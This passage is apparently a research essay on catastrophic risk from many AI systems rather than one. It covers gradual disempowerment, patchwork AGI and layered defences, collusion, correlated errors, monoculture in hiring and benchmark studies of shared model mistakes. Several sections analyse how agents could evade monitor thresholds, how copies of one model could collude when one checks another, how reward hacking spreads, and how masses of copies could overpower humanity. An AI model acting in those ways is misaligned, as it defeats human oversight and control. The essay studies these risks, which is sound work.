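In the decisive case, one superintelligence causes the disturbance and can reach nearly every part of society. In the accumulative case, many AI systems cause disturbances, each of which affects only some parts of society. Society can partly recover between disturbances, but it corrects itself less well each time.

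Kasirzadeh sets her main example in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made reasonable public debate nearly impossible, and criminals have turned household devices into networks for attacking power grids. Governments watch everyone, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. She chose these figures for the story, not as forecasts. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, people riot, and nobody trusts the information they would need to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

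Her definition requires only a modest final shock, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much of the collapse in this story comes from the accumulated damage and how much from the attack. A better illustration would start with an ordinary power cut that a country could have survived in 2025 but not in 2040.

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. Covid-19 is good evidence that damage can spread quickly, but the connected world recovered, so it does little to show that damage can be permanent.

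She responds to the complaint that nobody could track so many interacting harms by saying that the complexity is realistic, and that regulators could watch for early warnings as financial supervisors do. Such monitoring would be useful, but she does not say where the thresholds are, and she says that researchers still have to model these feedback loops and check the models against historical data. Until they do, the accumulative hypothesis describes how collapse could happen but gives little idea of how likely it is.

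### Losing influence by becoming unnecessary

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. For example, a person in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee, although hardly anyone involved in producing it cares about that person. Farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and the customer has money because somebody wants the customer's work too. Pay for labour has been about 60% of America's economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of it.

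People also steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think this influence depends on the institutions needing people. A strike puts little pressure on an employer who can replace the strikers with AI systems, and customers with no income have little spending to withhold in a boycott. Even governments that seized property and committed genocide relied on people, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. That limit might disappear once machines did the work people do now.

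A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. AI systems that produce most of the art, news and companionship could change what citizens want, and companies could spend their growing wealth on influencing both the state and its citizens. Citizens who lost influence over the economy, the state or culture would therefore find it harder to keep their influence over the other two.

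Several ordinary incentives push in this direction:

- Companies that keep people in charge of decisions may be slower than competitors that don't.
- It takes years to train a human expert, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power.
- Employers of people pay payroll taxes and obey minimum wage laws, and few such rules apply to AI.
- Students and employers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes the replacement more likely.

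The last incentive depends only on people expecting capable AI, so it could take effect before the systems can do the job.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps because they own shares or receive a basic income, but make fewer and fewer of the decisions that shape the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Nearly everyone would call absolute disempowerment a catastrophe, but whether relative disempowerment is one depends on how much a person values humanity's control over its future.

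The economic part of this argument is now a common way to describe slow loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, from capable AI to widespread use, lost jobs, and people who can't meet basic needs. On that path, much of the work of preventing harm comes after a model's release, in deciding where to use AI and how to support people without wages. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process, and that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough.

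### Would people let it happen?

Slow harm gives people time to organise. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He points out that all the feedback in their scenarios makes matters worse. Real societies also contain feedback that slows a trend, because people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and change the rules. He borrows a historian's comparison of technology to an open door, which people can decide not to walk through.

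This is a good criticism of how the scenarios treat resistance, but they do include some. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their wealth to influence both voters and governments. Christiano expects popular movements for reform, though badly aimed ones, and in Critch's scenario citizens demand a shutdown. But these writers mostly don't explain why resistance would fail every time, in every large country. Climate change shows that harm can persist for decades after people understand it, but also that some countries cut their emissions while others don't.

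Jedlička does not find resistance very reassuring either. If enough customers believe their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and make it fail, even if its finances are sound. Expectations about AI could cause serious social conflict in the same way, before any system was capable of taking control. He calls a sudden break of this kind a social singularity. A catastrophe involving many systems might then result more from people's response to the systems than from the systems themselves.

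Even a slow process could at some point become impossible to reverse. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves, they have no alternative to it, and it could stop them from undoing the change. He said that almost all the "people" doing anything in the world, most of them machines, would oppose going back.

This gives a clear reason why the harm would be permanent, but only if the systems together are more powerful than humanity. Thousands of biased hiring filters and scam chatbots could make a country poorer and angrier without being able to stop people from repairing the damage. Harm from such systems would be permanent only if something else prevented recovery, such as a collapse that destroyed the means of rebuilding.

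### Capable groups of limited agents

Weak systems might also become powerful by working together. Eric Drexler proposed AI services that would each do a single task, such as translating a contract or designing a circuit, and then stop. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) cites his model as one of several proposals for safer AI that involve multiple agents. But the same arrangement could be dangerous if nobody noticed how capable the services had become in combination.

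*Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, raises the concern that a group of AI systems could together do what none of them can do alone, and calls the result "patchwork AGI". Its example is a financial report that none of the four agents involved could have produced alone. One agent receives the request and asks a second to find company filings and market news. A third extracts the revenue and profit figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines everything into a summary.

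General agents can now do all four jobs, so the example is out of date, but the researchers also make an economic argument. The best general model is too expensive for most tasks, and businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents and for software that sends each job to the right one. The researchers expect specialists to cost slightly less even if frontier models become cheap.

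A small saving might not justify the effort of coordinating several agents. The researchers acknowledge that the number of connections will depend on how costly it is to deploy and coordinate agents. Standard protocols reduce that cost by letting agents from different companies find and use one another's skills. In *AI Colonies Are Coming*, Giansiracusa (2026) goes further and argues that the frontier of AI is already what a colony of models can accomplish together.

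A patchwork of agents could improve suddenly if someone introduced better software for dividing up the work, even if no individual agent changed. It might become generally intelligent without a product launch or on no obvious date. The DeepMind researchers therefore suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, and for clusters of agents that form lasting, unusually busy connections. They propose four layers of defence.

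| Layer | Purpose | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Limit the harm agents can do to one another and to the outside world | Controlled connections to real systems, automatic halts when activity surges, deposits that negligent agents lose |
| Baseline agent safety | Keep unreliable agents out | A dependable way to shut each agent down, resistance to malicious instructions |
| Monitoring and oversight | Catch dangerous group behaviour early | Trained human overseers, repeated simulated attacks, tools for tracing a failure to its cause |
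| Regulation | Provide authority from outside the market | Legal liability, insurance priced by risk, limits on how much computing power one group can gather |

One measure would charge agents that fill a shared database with repetitive text a fee based on how closely each entry resembles what is already there. Overseers would also keep some of their alarm thresholds secret and change them, since agents could otherwise learn to stay just below them.

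The researchers suggest that a market of agents might be easier to govern than one very capable model, because regulators can see transactions more easily than the reasoning inside a model. This idea has two large problems. First, the market is useful only if it affects the real world, and every connection that lets it do so is also a way for harm to get out. Second, layers of defence back one another up only if they fail in different circumstances. Some of the proposed judges and monitors are AI systems, and if they came from the same few models as the agents they were checking, a shared blind spot might make several layers fail at once.

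### Well-behaved agents in a badly behaved group

A group of agents can cause harm without becoming very intelligent. Hammond and colleagues sort these failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it. For example, two self-driving cars may both be trying to avoid a crash but follow incompatible rules about which should give way. In conflict, the agents have different goals, perhaps because they work for rival companies or armies. Collusion happens when agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete. *Distributional AGI Safety* cites economic research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high by watching the market, without exchanging messages.

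Making each agent loyal to its owner does not prevent conflict, because the owners may disagree. It could even make a conflict worse if each agent became better at pursuing its owner's interests. Hammond and colleagues also describe conditions that make all three failures more likely, such as private information, networks in which a small change affects everyone, and competition that favours aggressive agents. They add in a footnote that some risks come mainly from agents' incompetence or vulnerability, whatever their goals. These risks come closest to what people usually mean by harm from weak AI.

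In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) illustrate the effect of competition with a story about 100 fishing boats. When a radio message warns of whales ahead, 90 cautious captains turn back and have nothing to sell, while the other ten carry on and return with a full catch. Bariach and Law ask how many will turn back next time. They use the term "unruly swarms" for groups of agents whose joint behaviour nobody could predict from the alignment of each member.

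The whales are still better off with ten boats hunting them than with a hundred, and Bariach and Law agree that safer agents generally make a safer group. They warn about what happens over many trips if captains copy whoever earned the most or the careful ones go out of business. A harbourmaster who could fine the ten boats would change the outcome. Laws and reputations partly restrain people in this way, but mostly don't yet restrain AI agents. DeepMind has proposed deposits, identity checks and exclusions to provide similar restraints, but these wouldn't affect agents that trade elsewhere.

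### Are a million copies one agent?

Hammond and colleagues point out that software is easy to copy, so developers can spread the enormous cost of training a model over millions of instances. Holden Karnofsky estimated in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. These copies might overpower humanity even if none was cleverer than a capable person. Richard Ngo, in *AGIs as Collectives* (2020), likewise attributes people's power over chimpanzees to millions of humans learning from one another.

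Whether the copies would act as one agent depends partly on their goals. If training gave a model the goal of having as many digits of pi calculated as possible, it wouldn't matter which copy did the work, and any copy might allow itself to be switched off to help the rest. If training gave it the goal of scoring high on its own task, each copy would have a separate goal. Identical weights make copies likely to reason alike and make the same mistakes, but two copies negotiating for a buyer and a seller would still be opponents.

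Copies of a model with compatible aims could cooperate unusually well. *Distributional AGI Safety* notes that they can exchange information very quickly, and that one coordinating agent could deal directly with every other, so the group might need few layers of management. They also wouldn't need a leader who understood the whole plan. *AI: the swarm is here*, an essay about a group of agents that shared a message board, points out that useful discoveries could persist and spread there without any agent knowing everything. Such cooperation is a problem for safety teams that use one copy of a model to check another, because the two might collude.

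Someone who expects the worst harm to come from a single agent could reasonably count a well-coordinated group of copies of one model as one. The difference between such a group and a single agent would matter mainly for prevention, because breaking the links between the copies might stop the group without changing the model.

The production web is harder to describe as a single agent, and Critch deliberately avoids calling his processes agents. The web has no overall goal, so developers can correct only the goals of individual companies and the conditions under which they compete.

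### Many systems, but not necessarily weak ones

Most of these arguments rely on very capable AI. In Christiano's account, systems learn to manipulate people so well that human reasoning can't compete. In Critch's, software runs companies and designs its own improvements. Kulveit and colleagues assume machines that can replace people at nearly all mental work, though not a sudden jump in ability or any plan to seize power. So even if these arguments are sound, they don't show that weak systems are the greater danger.

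Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis depends less on advanced AI, because propaganda, fraud, surveillance and unreliable automation could all come from systems well behind the frontier. Many of the failures that Hammond and colleagues describe do not require highly intelligent systems either. These harms are the strongest reason to worry about weak AI, although the claim that the damage would be permanent has the least support here.

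If open-weight models stay only months behind the frontier, the capability that these arguments depend on may arrive in many systems at about the same time, under owners with different aims and standards of care. Evidence of rapid progress therefore supports the single-agent model less clearly than it first appears to, because it makes a capable planner more likely but also makes it more likely that many others will appear soon after the first.

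## How small failures add up

Whether many small failures amount to a disaster depends largely on whether they happen at the same time. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an AI system to schedule operations, and each system fails on 1% of days. On an average day, ten fail. That average is the same whether the failures are unrelated or all come from one faulty update, but a faulty update can make all 1,000 systems fail on the same day.

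If the failures are independent, the daily number of failures has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 3, so between 4 and 16 systems fail on nearly every day. If the error correlation, ρ, is 0.4, the standard deviation is about 63. If ρ is 1, no systems fail on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day.

Over ten years, the total number of failures is about the same in all three cases. Correlation therefore matters little for harms that simply add up, such as money lost to fraud, but it matters a great deal when harm grows faster than the number of failures. Suppose working hospitals can take patients from up to 50 that have failed. Independent failures would practically never exceed that limit, but if all the systems fail together, patients would have nowhere to go on three or four days a year.

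### The variance formula

Let N be the number of systems and p the chance that each one fails on a given day. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is p(1 − p) for one system. To get the variance of the total, add up the N separate variances, then add a term for each system paired with each other system. There are N(N − 1) of these terms, each equal to ρp(1 − p). This gives:

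Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For the hospitals, Np(1 − p) is 9.9. With ρ at 0.4, the bracket is 1 + 999 × 0.4, or 400.6. The product is about 3,966, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 63.

Survey statisticians call the bracketed term the design effect. They have long used it because four members of one household give a pollster less information than four strangers do. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply it to repeated answers from one AI model. They point out that the correlation can differ between pairs. If every system has the same failure rate, the average correlation across pairs gives the right variance.

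The effective number, N_eff, is the number of independent systems whose average failure rate would vary as much as that of the N correlated ones. Setting the two variances equal gives:

N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

As N grows, the 1 in the bracket becomes negligible, the N in the numerator cancels the N in the denominator, and N_eff levels off at 1/ρ.

| Error correlation (ρ) | Standard deviation of daily failures among 1,000 systems | N_eff of 10 systems | N_eff of 100 | N_eff of 1,000 | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
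|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 10 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 63 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 99 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The benefit of adding more copies of an AI model can level off quickly. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) found that 40 copies of one model were worth about 1.5 independent forecasters, hardly more than five copies were worth.

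The row for 0.01 may be the most worrying. Two of the hospital systems would fail on the same day about twice in 10,000 days, compared with once by chance alone. Hardly any test would detect that difference, yet across 1,000 systems it triples the standard deviation.

### What the correlation leaves out

Error correlation describes pairs of systems, so it doesn't determine how bad the worst day will be. Suppose that on 40% of days all the hospitals rely on one shared server, which fails 1% of the time, and on other days they run separately. Then ρ is 0.4, and all 1,000 fail on one day in 250. Now suppose there is no shared server, but conditions vary smoothly from day to day, following a beta distribution, and ρ is again 0.4. More than half the systems still fail on about one day in 190, but all of them fail on only about one day in two million. Estimating the risk of a total failure therefore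 requires knowing why failures coincide.

N_eff can also mislead people who use AI systems to check one another. Suppose 1,001 checkers vote on whether a scan shows a tumour, each is right 60% of the time, and ρ is again 0.4. N_eff is then only 2.5, and three independent checkers would reach the right verdict 65% of the time, so someone relying on N_eff would think the large panel a waste of money. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes a kind of correlation for which that conclusion is wrong. If the checkers all copy one shared answer 40% of the time and decide independently otherwise, the majority is right 84% of the time. If they never copy, but some scans fool most of them, the majority's accuracy can be as low as 63%.

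The cause of the correlation also determines what would reduce it. Suppose each of five lenders has a model with a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting an applicant. If the lenders trained their models on separate data, the chance that all five reject her is one in 100,000. If they share one model, it is 10%. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask how close lenders can get to the lower figure if they all train on the same data. When an error comes from random choices made during training, training again can fix it. When the data contain nobody like the applicant, every model is likely to make the same mistake. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of missing a group that makes up one person in 1,000, while a sample of 5,000 has a less than 1% chance of missing it.

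### Many weak attempts or one strong one

Attackers can tolerate a very high failure rate, because a single success may be enough. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A system that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the attack with probability 0.8^20, or 1.2%, compared with 82% for a system that gets each step right 99% of the time.

If the weaker system has 100 independent tries and no penalty for failure, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.012)^100, or about 70%. With 147 tries, its chance matches that of the stronger system on a single attempt. But if the first failure alerts the defender, who then closes the hole, the weaker system's chance stays at 1.2%. If each failure instead has a one-in-20 chance of giving the attacker away, the weaker system's chance of ever succeeding is just under 20%, even with unlimited tries.

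The stronger system's advantage grows with the length of the task. With 40 steps, the weaker system needs about 8,300 tries to match one attempt by the stronger system, and with 100 steps it needs more than two billion. This supports the view that weak systems can't replace one system that can carry out many steps in a row without failing.

However, that advantage depends on a single mistake ending the attack. If the weaker system can tell when a step has gone wrong and gets up to three chances at each, its success rate per step rises to 99.2%, and it completes the 20-step attack 85% of the time. That is slightly better than the stronger system does with one chance at each step. A group of mediocre agents that check one another's work could improve in the same way, provided the checkers don't miss the same mistakes the workers do.

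Repeated tries by one model are often far from independent. METR, a non-profit research group, runs AI systems repeatedly on the same software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 83% of these sets of runs were all successes or all failures. If the runs had been independent, with the same chance of success on all tasks of a given length, the figure would have been about 60%. A formula in Bay and Yearick's paper gives the chance that at least one of a hundred tries at one target succeeds. If some targets are much harder than others, so that ρ is 0.4, that chance is about 8%, even though the average chance per try is still 1.2%. An attacker can get round this by moving to another target, unless they need to get into a particular one, such as a specific power station.

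The attacker also has to recognise which attempts succeeded. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 answers by a small language model to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. The right answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45%. A thief can tell when the money has arrived, but someone using a weak model to design a weapon might end up with a hundred designs and no safe way to find out which ones work.

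Weak attempts are therefore best suited to harms where failures go unnoticed and set the attackers back little, any of many targets will do, and success is easy to recognize. Fraud is a good example. Weak attempts are poorly suited to taking control from a government that is watching for trouble, unless the attackers can split the plan into steps that they can check and repeat without alerting anyone.

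### Does the chance of failure stay the same?

The 20-step example assumes that every step is equally risky. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found a similar pattern in METR's data. The chance of failure was roughly constant for each minute a person would need for the task, so doubling a task's length squared the chance of success. For instance, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

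In February 2026, Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a new analysis suggesting that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task. If an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks, a constant failure rate implies that it will complete 0.1% of ten-hour tasks, while the falling rate that Ord reports for most AI agents implies about 6%. A hundred independent tries at a ten-hour task would almost always include a success under the falling rate, compared with 9% of the time under the constant rate.

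But the rate may not really be falling. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves can't show whether the risk falls within each task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern even if that risk is constant or rising. Repeated runs of the same task contain more information. Zhao used them, along with assumptions that the data can't verify, and found that a constant or falling risk did not fit five frontier models in an earlier METR dataset. In a newer dataset, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times.

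A 6% success rate on ten-hour tasks could mean that an agent has a small chance of completing each task, in which case repeated attempts make success more likely. It could also mean that the agent nearly always completes 6% of the tasks and never completes the others, in which case a thousand attempts at a task are little better than one.

### Failures that cause other failures

Failures can also coincide because one causes another. If a bank's payment system stops, for example, a supplier's ordering system could run out of credit and a factory could close. Using a different AI model in each organisation might not prevent this, but a backup payment system would. The backup would not help if every organisation had installed the same faulty model.

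Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. One failure causes R others, which cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the original failure, is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

Lowering R from 0.95 to 0.8 cuts the total from 20 to 5, so when R is close to 1, a modest improvement in containment prevents most of the damage.

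The average size of an incident can differ greatly from the typical size. Suppose R is 0.95 and the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of chance events. More than half of all incidents then stop at one or two failures, while a few reach hundreds. Several years without a large incident would therefore be weak evidence that R was safely low.

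When R is below 1, every chain of failures eventually dies out. Above 1, the process "may continue indefinitely", according to *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011). With R at 1.5 and the same Poisson assumption, about 42% of chains still die out by chance, and the rest keep growing until somebody intervenes or little is left to fail.

Someone who checks one industry at a time can miss the danger. Suppose each failed bank causes an average of 0.5 further bank failures and one shop failure, while each failed shop causes 0.5 further shop failures and 0.4 bank failures. A regulator who looked only at banks, or only at shops, would calculate an R of 0.5, but R for the two together is about 1.13. *Directed Cascades Generate New Critical Universality Classes* (2026) gives an exact formula for the expected total number of failures with any number of types, as long as the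 combined R stays below 1.

The model is easy to use because it leaves out almost everything about how failures spread. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) applied it to blackouts and states that it omits the layout of the grid, the flow of power and the operators' response. The model also assumes an unlimited number of things that can fail and a constant R, but R might fall as engineers disconnect damaged equipment, or rise as they become overwhelmed.

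Similar mathematics can describe mistakes that pass between AI agents. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), errors grow if agents adopt them from one another faster than they correct them, after adjusting for how closely the group is connected. But a single measure of spread is less informative for small groups. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) simulated networks of 32 agents and found that the chance of an outbreak varied with the number of connections, even when this measure stayed the same. Cheating may also spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) studies it among agents that can see one another's work.

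### How a better algorithm can make everyone worse off

So far, the harm has come from systems that break or that someone misuses. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when it works as intended and is more accurate than the alternatives. The proof, illustrated with hiring, also explains why firms might choose to share an algorithm.

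Two firms each want to hire one of three candidates. Ana is worth 10 to either firm, Ben 5, and Carl nothing, but the firms don't know this. Each firm can have its own recruiter rank the candidates or buy a ranking produced by an algorithm. The recruiters make independent errors, but if both firms buy the algorithm's ranking, they get the same one. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

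Kleinberg and Raghavan often use a standard model in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Suppose each such mistake makes a ranking 2 times less likely for a recruiter and 2.2 times less likely for the algorithm. The algorithm is then slightly better, putting Ana first 60% of the time, compared with 57% for a recruiter. These are the average values of the person a firm hires:

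| | The other firm uses its recruiter | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiter | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

Each firm does better by buying the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both buy it. Each then gets 6.19, although each would have got 6.21 if both had kept their recruiters.

When both firms switch to the algorithm, the firm that hires first gains about 0.25 because its top choice is more reliable. The firm that hires second loses about 0.27 because it has to take the second name on the same list. Its own recruiter might have noticed Ana when the first firm overlooked her.

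By the theorem, for recruiters of any given accuracy, some more accurate algorithm will create this trap if two conditions hold. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate is better on average than its second. Second, a firm hiring second does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

The trap can be very small. In the example, each firm loses about 0.2%, and the trap exists only if the algorithm's accuracy figure is between about 2.14 and 2.22. If the algorithm were less accurate, the firms would not both choose it, and if it were more accurate, both would be better off using it. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example in which the loss is about 4%. In another standard model of ranking, the first condition never holds and sharing an algorithm does no harm.

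Earlier work left open how large the loss could be. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proved that firms choosing hiring algorithms selfishly always get at least half the best possible total value, however many firms and algorithms there are. The proof assumes that no candidate has negative value and that rankings are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. The guarantee weakens if the rankings are systematically biased, which worries many critics of hiring algorithms.

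Raghavan himself now thinks critics have exaggerated the dangers of monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that human recruiters don't make independent errors either. Many of them overrate good-looking candidates, for example. The paper also argues that a shared algorithm need not leave more people without work. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will miss out under any system, and a runner-up at one firm may be the top remaining candidate at the next. This is a good reply to the claim that one rejection by a shared hiring filter means rejection everywhere. It is less convincing when each firm accepts everyone above a fixed score, as a lender might, because a mistake in a shared score could then exclude someone from every lender.

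Hedden and Raghavan also suggest combining many algorithms into one, though they doubt this is practical. In their simulations, firms hired the best people when they all used the average of their separate estimates. Averaging would restore much of the information that firms lose by sharing one algorithm, but every firm would still depend on the same combined system, and a fault in it could affect them all at once. The theorem covers only the quality of ordinary decisions, so it leaves out that risk. It does show that a firm can have good reason to adopt a shared system even when doing so makes other firms worse off, so errors could become more correlated without anyone wanting that.

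## Benchmark measurements of shared errors between models

Calculating the probability of joint failure requires a value for ρ, which is easy to estimate from benchmarks. Hundreds of models have answered the same test questions, so anyone with their answers can check whether the models get the same questions wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using data from two public leaderboards. The leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford University's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took only the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer. Leaving out correct answers keeps two accurate models from appearing similar merely because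 both answer most questions correctly.

HELM's questions have four options, so two models that both answer wrongly would agree 33% of the time if they chose at random. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance figure to 13%, and the average pair agreed 42% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer both failed about 22% of the HELM questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of those, so a customer who bought from both companies as a precaution would have gained almost nothing. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

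Models shared more mistakes if they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for those factors. On HELM, their estimates imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure would be about 74%.

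Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because exam writers include wrong options that will tempt someone who half understands the subject. Two students who have never met will often choose the same one. The better a student is, the larger the share of their remaining mistakes that will come from these options. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores differences in how hard questions are and how close wrong answers are to the truth.

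### Are better models more alike?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an older measure of overlap. Suppose two models each get 90% of questions right. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results would match on 82%. If the results actually match on 91%, the models have gone half of the way from 82% to 100%, and they score 0.5:

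Score = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

When the two models are equally accurate, this score equals ρ. Goel and colleagues refined it to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the probability each model assigns to each option.

One study applied a similarity measure to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy in all 14 subjects of one set of hard questions and on most tasks in another set. Most alternative measures also rose, but one that compared the models' full probabilities stayed flat.

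Joint failures can become less common even as models' errors become more similar, because better models also make fewer mistakes. If two models are each wrong on 40% of questions and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.3, both are wrong on about 23% of questions. If their successors are each wrong on 10% and ρ has doubled to 0.6, both are wrong on about 6%.

The rise is more worrying if one model checks another. If their errors were independent, a checker that is wrong 10% of the time would miss 10% of the other model's mistakes, but with ρ at 0.6 it would miss 64%. So individual AI systems could become safer while using one to check another became a much weaker safeguard than it appeared.

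Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged a small model from its own family to be 71% correct and Meta's much larger Llama-3.1-70B to be 67% correct, although Llama had scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the small model 41%. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. A judge that relies on its own answers will mark a correct answer wrong when it gets the question wrong itself.

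### Twenty employers and one applicant

Kim and colleagues also tested how shared errors might affect job applicants. They had 20 models rate 60 real CVs against 30 real job descriptions, then simulated 20 firms hiring for the same kind of job. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants on its model's list. If the firms had chosen independently, the chance that all 20 would reject a given applicant would be 0.75^20, or 0.3%. When each firm picked one of the 20 models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If every firm had used the same model, 75% would have got none.

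Using different models therefore helped a lot, but it still left far more people rejected by every firm than independent decisions would have. However, the 0.3% figure assumes that firms choose interviewees at random. All 20 firms should reject an applicant who can't do the job, and careful human recruiters would agree about many such cases. The 20% figure doesn't show how many of the excluded applicants were suitable, so it is an upper limit on the harm from shared errors in this simulation.

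In a second simulation, each of 30 firms had one vacancy and moved down its list when an applicant turned it down. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because the favoured applicants had many offers to choose from. But applying to more firms helped less. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find work if the firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used one model. Among the markets that used AI, firms did worst when they all shared a single model, which is broadly consistent with Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem. They did best with the newest model from each AI company. Those models agreed with one another more than a random selection did, but they were better at judging applicants, which made up for the loss of variety.

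### Hard questions or shared flaws?

Researchers call it a monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same AI model, or on models that behave alike. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that measurements of monoculture depend heavily on how much agreement the researcher considers normal and which models the researcher includes. Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, so he is partly criticizing his own earlier method.

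The first choice matters because unrelated models can agree just because the same questions are hard for both. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Two unrelated models each get 90% of the easy questions right and 30% of the hard ones, so both score 60%. Someone who knew only those scores would expect the models to be both right or both wrong on 52% of questions. In fact, their results match on 82% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones, or 70% overall. The formula that Goel and colleagues started from gives a ρ of about 0.38, even though the models share no flaw and neither influences the other's mistakes.

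To correct for this, Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. They estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, then checked whether the models still agreed more than those estimates implied. They also gave each answer option its own difficulty to account for tempting wrong answers. The models on both leaderboards appeared strongly correlated when the researchers ignored difficulty, as earlier work had found. The excess agreement shrank substantially once they included it, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

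Goel and colleagues also examined difficulty and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They sorted questions by how many models answered them correctly and found that similarity was about the same at every level, with a slight rise for the hardest questions. One likely reason for the conflict is that their measure assumes an independent model would spread its mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If every model favors the same wrong option, sorting by difficulty won't remove the resulting agreement. Goel and colleagues were also trying to explain why similarity rises with ability, while Jo and colleagues were measuring how much similarity there is to explain.

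It would be easy to conclude that monoculture was mostly an illusion. But the correction can also hide a real one, for the following reasons:

1. Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is for AI models, so the researcher has to estimate it from how many of the models in the data get it wrong.
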